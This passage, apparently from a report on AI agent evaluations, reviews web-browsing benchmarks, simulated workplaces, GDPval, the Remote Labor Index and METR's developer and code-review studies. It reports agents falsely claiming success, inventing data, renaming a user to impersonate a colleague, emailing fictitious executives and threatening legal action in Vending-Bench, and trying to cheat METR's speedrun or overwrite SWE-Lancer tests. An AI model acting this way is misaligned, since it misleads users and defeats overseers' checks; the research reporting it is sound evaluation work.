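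Sometimes the agent understands the constraint but fails to apply it. In one task, Operator had to find flights from London to New York arriving between 8 and 11 p.m., but it didn't set the website's time slider correctly. It did catch some of these mistakes. While looking for a blazer on Uniqlo's website, it clicked blue instead of black, then noticed and corrected it.

False reports of success are worse for the user because they hide the failure. When Browser Use was asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, it reported that it had found some, but its list included a Honda in Wisconsin and another in California. A user who read only the first sentence of the answer would have thought the task was done.

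Websites also block agents. Lù and colleagues had to change the search engine for one set of live tasks because the default one blocked automated browsers, making the tasks impossible. For *Back to Basics* (2026), researchers waited two minutes between runs on the same site because bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased. They still dropped nine websites that blocked their network.

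Some interruptions are deliberate safeguards. In October 2025, a reporter asked ChatGPT Atlas to collect contact details from a mailbox and put them in a spreadsheet. The reporter wanted to do other things online in the meantime, but Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI's "Agent Mode" surf the web for us* says a warning appeared: "Sensitive: ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." This restriction may prevent serious mistakes, but users lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

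Developers acknowledge another reliability problem, which is that hostile text on a web page can divert an agent from the user's task.

### Tests of the 2025 products

Among 2025 products, Operator has the strongest independent evidence, from the study by Xue and colleagues. They also found it slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks.

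The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran a dozen model configurations from 2025 on the same 300 tasks, mostly in two open scaffolds. Its results page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists a top score of 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct; GPT-5 scored 32.0% in its other entry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% and 28.3% at its standard setting, well below the 56.3% that Xue and colleagues measured for Claude Computer Use 3.7. The comparison is loose because the two teams worked at different times, but it suggests that a scaffold can matter about as much as a newer model. These results therefore can't replace tests of ChatGPT agent or any other finished product.

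The same team's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* covers 33 research tasks on the live web, each of which takes a person several minutes. The best result was 38.8%, for o3.

Evidence about the AI browsers comes mostly from journalists, who try a few tasks on their own accounts. TidBITS's *Can Agentic Web Browsers Count?* describes a test in which a reviewer had several of them compile lists of people registered for running events. Atlas got two events entirely right, but for the third it replaced many runners with invented people and added four extra registrants. The reviewer discovered this only by comparing the spreadsheet with the official list, and would otherwise have given Atlas an A. The reviewer gave Perplexity's Comet a D.

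Consumer Reports tested Atlas, Comet and the Copilot Mode of Microsoft's Edge browser on booking a restaurant table, comparing laptops and summarizing email. Atlas displayed a warning that it was experimental before it started using the booking site OpenTable. Reviews like these involve real accounts and bookings, which most benchmarks avoid, but a handful of attempts can't establish a success rate. There is even less independent evidence about ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

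Steel.dev, a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents, lists Atlas at 71% on Online-Mind2Web. That would put it about ten points above Operator, although the listed scores do not all come from the same kind of judge. OpenAI has since retired Atlas too, according to a notice on its *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

### The best results of 2026

By 2026, several developers reported scores of 90% or more on Online-Mind2Web. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists Browser Use's commercial agent at 97.0%, GPT-5.4 at 93.0%, and a scaffold called ABP with Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%.

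A score of 97% means nine failures in 300 tasks. Even if all nine were hard tasks, Browser Use's agent would have completed 65 of the 74 hard ones. One hard task, described in Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, was to find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa. Müller runs Browser Use, which scored the agent with its own judge. An earlier Browser Use agent had a claimed score of 89% on WebVoyager but scored 30% in the test by Xue and colleagues.

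On Steel.dev's list, the agent Navigator scored 78.7% when people judged it and 64.7% when WebJudge did. Because judges can differ this much, a ranking of agents at 90%, 93% and 97% means very little unless the same judge scored them all. But the improvement since Operator is probably real. Even if each of the three top scores were ten points too high, the agents would still have completed between 80% and 87% of the tasks, compared with Operator's 61%.

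An agent that does well on Online-Mind2Web may still fail at other things people do online. *ClawBench* (2026) has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, and many require the agent to submit something, not just find information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did substantially worse on these tasks than on established browser tests.

### Limits of live tests

Tasks on live websites go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original 2023 Mind2Web collection and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated solution. They plan to replace such tasks in Online-Mind2Web with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but two agents tested a year apart will face slightly different tasks.

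Researchers also differ in which tasks they leave out. *Back to Basics* removed 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were outdated or impossible from the researchers' network, which raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. The automatic judge had passed the agent on 17 of the removed tasks, so either some of them were still possible or the judge was wrong. *WebXSkill* (2026) also excluded websites with CAPTCHAs or inaccessible tasks. Such exclusions make comparisons between agents fairer, but they make a live test more like one run on copied websites.

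Nobody can repeat a live run exactly, because prices, stock and page layouts change between attempts. Each of the 22 results on the Princeton page for Online-Mind2Web comes from a single run, so the agents' consistency, measured by pass^k, is unknown. *BrowseComp-Plus* avoids this problem for search questions by giving every agent the same fixed collection of web documents. That works for finding facts, but not for tasks such as placing an order, which a saved page can't process.

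Tests that do include orders and applications have a different problem, because a tester can't buy 300 plane tickets to check an agent's choices. *ClawBench* lets agents work on the real platforms but prevents unintended side effects. This makes it safe to test steps such as submitting a form, but it leaves out what happens afterwards, such as a declined card or a seat that sells out during payment.

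## Simulated workplaces and paid professional work

In a simulated workplace, an agent can message colleagues, order stock or run out of money, and its early decisions affect its later work. The tester can reset everything afterwards. Other tests use real commissions and compare an agent's finished work with what a professional delivered. In 2025 the best agent completed 30% of the tasks in a mock software company. In one test of real professional work, the best model performed almost as well as experts, but in another the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects.

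### A mock software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software startup with working internal websites. The agent has a work computer with a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and can open the company's code, shared documents, task lists and chat system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the agent's colleagues in the chat. Each colleague has a name, a role and responsibilities, and some tasks require information that only a particular colleague can give.

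The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. The team drew on a US government database of occupations, their own work experience and lists brainstormed with language models. Writing and checking the tasks took 20 people about 3,000 hours.

Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. If the agent has to start a server, for example, it earns points for copying the code, building the program and getting the server to respond. Short programs check most of the points, and a language model judges results that are too unstructured for a program. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it also gets a partial score:

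partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns three of four points therefore scores 37.5%, and one that earns all four scores 100%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3% of the tasks with an average partial score of 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, these results imply that it earned about 48% of the points on an average task but only about 26% on the tasks it failed to complete, so most of its failures were not near misses. GPT-4o, in the same scaffold, completed 8.6%.

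Agents did best at software engineering, which many people would find the hardest of these jobs. They did worst at data science, administration and finance, where many models completed nothing. Administrative and financial tasks often involve collecting details from several people, filling in spreadsheets or reading scanned documents. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on coding, which has plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative records private.

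Some of the agents' failures would be surprising in a person. One agent asked its colleague Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Other agents got stuck on the shared-document site because they could not close a welcome message. In another run, the agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask, so it renamed another user to match, much like the agent in the Alex Turner case that Wang and colleagues describe.

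Xu and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks, so nobody knows how 30% compares with a competent employee's score. They also chose mostly concrete tasks with clear goals so that a program could score them. An agent's success rate could be much lower on open-ended work, such as designing a system or thinking up a product.

### A vending machine for months on end

Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 27 steps per task in the mock company, while runs in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) last up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson kept each decision simple so that failures would mainly show whether an agent could stay on task.

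The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for its vending machine. It looks up products, emails wholesalers, sets prices, and tells a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to stock the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the time of year and the variety of products. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000, so it has a notepad and two other kinds of storage.

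The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play for five hours. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
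| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average result was 2.6 times the human's, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the shortest. In its best run, it tracked daily sales of each product and identified higher sales at weekends, a pattern the human player had missed.

Most breakdowns began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. A wholesaler's email gave the expected arrival date, and that morning the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods were not due until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have checked again that evening, but the agents looked for a more serious explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, emailed a nonexistent executive team, and announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee continued to be charged,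 the model tried to report it to the FBI as a financial crime.

Other models failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, cutting its deadline from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini kept writing for about 1,300 messages that it would move to the next day, but it never made the tool call to do so.

Backlund and Petersson argue that long inputs alone did not cause these breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling, on average, 51 days after its history reached the 30,000-token limit and its input stopped growing. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the history reached the limit and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse when it could see more of its history. This is fairly good evidence that growing input is not the whole cause, but a few runs per model are not enough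 to identify the full cause. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured may contribute, since a history full of alarmed emails makes another alarmed email more likely.

Net worth is also an imperfect measure of how well an agent runs a business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 because it went wrong so early that the agent had paid only $24 in fees. This $476 was more than the average result of four of the other models, including GPT-4o, which sold 258 items per run. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run, the agent kept ordering new products while it already had stock in storage, so much of its net worth was unsold goods.

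The published results cover models from early 2025 or before. Andon Labs, the company that created the test, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, and a version in which several agents compete. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket. All of them use simulated customers, unlike the real shops that agents have since run.

### Scoring rules that pass an idle agent

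*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty replies scores 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known test, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%. In 38% of these tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes if the database is unchanged at the end.

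Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in July 2025. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without having the skill being tested, or fail despite having it, and seven had scoring rules that could give a result the wrong score. The table shows the main new problems they found.

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Impossible tasks reward doing nothing | An idle agent scores 38% |
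| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests vary the inputs too little | Share of correct programs about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient text matching and an unchecked model judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed | One agent's score 28 points too low |

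The table mixes errors in published scores with weaknesses that an agent could exploit. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking programs that a model had written. In SWE-Lancer, Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes, but this doesn't mean the agents with published scores did so.

τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, 19 of which are impossible, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. Subtracting 38 percentage points from other agents' scores would not correct for this, because a good agent would also pass the impossible tasks, by reading the rules and refusing. An agent that scores 38% could have done nothing, or it could have solved 19 of the 31 possible tasks and mishandled every impossible one. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would distinguish these agents.

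The OSWorld error applies only to the 46 Chrome tasks, 13 of which no longer worked. Those 13 are 28% of the Chrome tasks, so they would lower an agent's Chrome score by 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all of them. Across OSWorld's 369 tasks, they could lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

### GDPval

An idle agent gets no credit when experts judge the finished work, as they do in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer and that account for a large share of wages. They come from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, and each task went through at least three human reviews.

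The published results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. The median task takes an expert five hours, and the longest takes 100. The model receives a detailed request, often with reference files, and returns work such as a report, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing.

Experts from the same occupation then compare the results with a professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The team ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models had recognizable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for instance, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

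Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. OpenAI ran the test and a competitor's model won, so favoritism is not an obvious explanation for the result.

The 47.6% figure is close to parity, but it counts ties in the model's favor, so experts preferred the model's work less often than that. They preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. Experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls any preference rate towards 50%, so the true gap between the models and the professionals may be somewhat wider.

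Some of GPT-5's losses were due to cosmetic flaws. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its files into images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. In ordinary jobs, people often have to work out such details for themselves.

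### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, most of which clients had already paid freelancers to complete. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include building games, designing products, drawing up architectural plans, editing video and analyzing data.

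The professionals reported how long each project took and what it cost. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. In total, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

Three evaluators spend about 11 minutes comparing each result with the professional's version, then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues define the automation rate as the share of results that pass. They first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

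Manus, a commercial agent, had the highest automation rate at launch, 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Each agent therefore succeeded on only two to six of the 240 projects, so their ranking means little. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly every project fails.

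Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successful results were mostly logos, sound effects, audio editing, reports and interactive charts.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a best automation rate of 16.1% in July 2026, more than six times the launch figure. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The previous record, held by Claude Opus 4.6, was about 4.2%, so most of the rise came with the newest models.

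### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests included GPT-5, so it is the best model for comparing them. It beat or nearly matched professionals in a large share of GDPval comparisons but completed almost none of the freelance projects.

| | GDPval (220 tasks) | Remote Labor Index (240 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Input files | With about two-thirds of tasks | With every project |
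| What the judges decide | Which result is better | Whether a client would accept it |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Every freelance project comes with the material needed to complete it, so missing files can't explain the gap. Length probably explains some of it. GPT-5 and other models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, and the median freelance project takes 2.3 times as long. Under Ord's half-life formula, a success rate of 39% would fall to about 11% on tasks 2.3 times as long (0.39^2.3). The comparison is rough because a preference rate is not quite a success rate. But 11% is still well above GPT-5's 1.7%, and Ord's formula tends to underestimate success on longer tasks, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

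The difference between preference and acceptance matters less than it seems, and judging acceptance may even produce higher scores. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. They most often called it acceptable but weaker, and in 23% of cases they thought it was better. If GDPval's judges had only decided whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would probably have scored much higher than 39%. The Remote Labor Index is stricter than the word "accept" suggests, because the work must satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version does. Its evaluators also know which version is the professional's, which could bias them, though this is unlikely to have affected their judgment of an eight-second video.

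The kind of work is probably the biggest cause. Most GDPval tasks require one file, often a document or spreadsheet, which a model can largely produce by writing text or code. A freelance project may require several files that must be consistent, such as different views of the same building. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work when that meant watching a video, playing a game or inspecting a 3D model. The researchers also left out some work that agents do comparatively well, such as back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform.

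GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to people or on unwritten knowledge of a workplace, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve a team or discussion with the client, so neither score measures how much professional work AI can do. In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that score higher on such tests to be more useful. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

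### What a usable result costs

GPT-5 completed GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as an expert and at about 1/474 of the cost. Those ratios leave out the time someone needs to check the work and redo it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the savings for an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the model's work is worse than a professional's:

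expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes, H is 404 minutes, and w is 0.39. The expected time is 360 minutes, so experts work only 1.12 times as fast as they would alone. The cost falls by a similar factor, 1.18. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, and using it would have made the expert slower.

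Under this formula, a fast model saves time only if its win rate is higher than the review time divided by the expert's time, which is about 27% here. Even a model that always won would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast because the review would still take 109 minutes, so faster checking would help more than a faster model.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic in some ways. An expert could use work that is acceptable but not better than a professional's, or fix a flawed draft instead of starting again. The formula also leaves out any review of a human employee's work. But it omits the damage from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, too. About 3% of GPT-5's losing results were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

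In 2025, Manus completed freelance projects worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of all 240. Even if Manus had been free, a client with all 240 projects could have saved no more than that, and would first have had to find the few good results among more than 200 bad ones.

In summer 2026, METR proposed comparing costs by how much improvement a given budget buys, rather than by having an agent complete a fixed task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the resulting measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which agents and people produce the same improvement. Agents often find easy improvements cheaply but then make little progress, while further spending on human work keeps producing gains, so agents are the better buy only below that budget.

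METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run, including the computing for their experiments. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. People would be expected to gain about 1.3% by spending $3,300 and about 4% by spending the full $10,000.

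The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but that many were unoriginal adjustments to settings. He liked one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 best. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The human cost used in the comparison is very uncertain. METR based its estimate on interviews with two leading contributors and on Claude Opus 4.6's estimates of the effort behind each improvement. If the true human cost were twice as high and an agent had already stopped making progress, the agent's expenditure horizon would roughly double. The agents also started from code that people had been optimizing for almost two years. If the estimate of 16 hours includes earlier and easier improvements, the comparison is biased against the agents.

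METR tested agents on only one project and did not include the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had the agents work alone, although researchers usually work with them. A person who knows when to use an agent could in theory get more done for the same money than either could alone, but METR's earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. METR says settling the question would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

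## Experiments with developers and code reviewers

In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks and barred them from using it on the rest. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. Later studies of code that agents wrote on their own help explain the slowdown. They found that much of the code that passed its tests was not good enough to use.

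### The 2025 trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI speeds programmers up. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster, but they were writing a very basic web server, a task that AI models have probably seen many times in training. Others counted lines of code or completed changes, which can increase without a gain in productivity if the AI writes longer code or people split work into smaller pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by timing real tasks that the developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI.

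The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split anything longer than about two hours into parts, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

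On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. They used the agent on 55% of these tasks, so the trial measured a mix of agents and simpler assistance. Developers usually recorded their screens, submitted their code for the project's normal review, and reported how long they had worked.

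The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The table shows what people expected and what happened, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
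| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes |

The developers were wrong about how AI would affect the time their tasks took, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

The raw averages show an even larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

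log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time the task would take without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect of AI is β. Because the formula uses logarithms, a β of 0.174 means that a task takes e^0.174, or 1.19, times as long when AI is allowed.

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and one alternative method that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval, so AI may have made little difference. The data are much harder to reconcile with the 20% time saving that the developers believed they had made.

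### The explanations METR tested

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. With only 246 tasks, they could not test so many explanations reliably, and they call this part of the analysis speculative.

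One likely cause is overconfidence in the AI. The developers were free to stop using it if they noticed it was slowing them down, but they kept using it because they thought it helped.

They also knew their own code very well. AI slowed them more on kinds of tasks they had done before. One developer who was new to Git hooks, programs that run automatically when code changes, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another said an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code. The projects' size, complexity and unwritten rules added to the slowdown. A developer might know that an odd line had to stay because old data depended on it, while the AI did not.

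The AI's suggestions were unreliable, too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Together, that would be about nine minutes of a task that took 71 minutes instead of 60, not counting the time spent writing prompts. The time they saved on coding and looking things up evidently didn't make up for this extra work.

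Several simpler explanations for the slowdown did not fit. Developers who used comparable editors with and without AI took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was not the cause. Developers who completed all their assigned tasks slowed down by 21%, so unfinished tasks are unlikely to have distorted the result. The result was almost the same when task times came from the length of the recordings instead of developers' reports. Developers broke the ban on AI in only three of the 54 recordings that METR checked.

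It is less clear whether more practice would have helped. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and AI slowed them about as much as the others. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including him reduced the apparent benefit of experience to roughly zero.

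Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Several said AI made programming less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Developers may also have done more on each task, since they wrote 47% more code relative to their forecasts when they could use AI. But that difference could be due to chance, and AI often writes more code to do the same thing.

In the discussion under *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, on the forum LessWrong, people disagreed about how far to generalize the result. One side warned against applying it beyond a particular kind of task and the models of early 2025. The other replied that people shouldn't start looking for reasons to dismiss a study just when it has shown their own memory to be wrong. The first side is right about the slowdown, and Becker and colleagues say much the same. But the developers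 misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a reason to be cautious about anyone's claim to have saved time with AI, including claims about newer tools.

### Working code that nobody would merge

METR's August 2025 comparison of automatic and holistic scoring used 18 tasks from this trial. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them alone, and none of the 15 patches (proposed code changes) that METR reviewed was ready to merge. The table lists their faults.

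| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

The documentation row has a smaller total because two tasks needed no documentation. Every patch had at least three of the five problems. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji. The agent's function worked, but it was unnecessarily long, didn't use an existing function that would have done part of the job, and came without adequate tests or documentation.

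METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 78 minutes on average. Taken literally, these estimates suggest that even a failed attempt usually saves time, which is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in the trial. They are probably too optimistic, because METR's reviewers could compare each patch with the finished human solution, which a developer at work doesn't have. A developer also has to write the request and wait for the result. METR calls the estimates very rough.

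### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

The August comparison covered few tasks, and METR's staff did the reviewing. For a larger test, METR used SWE-bench, a set of problems that people have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the problem description and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests that check whether it solved the problem without breaking anything else.

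Most developers reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers screened 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests to create it. They estimated that fewer than 10% of the 500 tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour.

In a study published in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because even good patches can fail a review, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of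 a model's patches, METR reported 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact adjustment.

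Maintainers often objected to the style or quality of the code, but they also found patches that broke other code or did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. The gap is not explained by maintainers being fussy, because METR got similar results when it counted every patch that they considered more than 80% of the way to being ready.

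The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because they got one attempt while the human developers could usually revise their patches after feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. But METR also helped the agents by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, a problem in all four passing patches in August. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose faster than acceptance rates across all five models, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available when released.

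### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company investigated the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

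Some tests required details that the agent could not have known. One accepted only solutions with a function called get_annotation, a name that never appeared in the task description. Others checked for features that the description didn't mention. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are flawed, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most about 84%.

Models could pass some of these tests by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that was missing from the task description but that the project had added in a later version. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. A model could therefore score higher because it had seen more of the answers, not because it was better at programming.

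The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, because contaminated tests can make competitors look better. That is possible, but OpenAI also presented evidence against its own model. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later retracted that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer test's tasks are broken. Some reject correct work, and others accept incomplete fixes.

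METR's maintainer study assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's audit of the Verified set found far more faulty tests, but it looked only at tasks that a strong model struggled with. The true gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions may be a little smaller than METR reports, but faulty tests can't explain why maintainers turned down so many patches that passed.

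### How agents with hour-long horizons can slow people down

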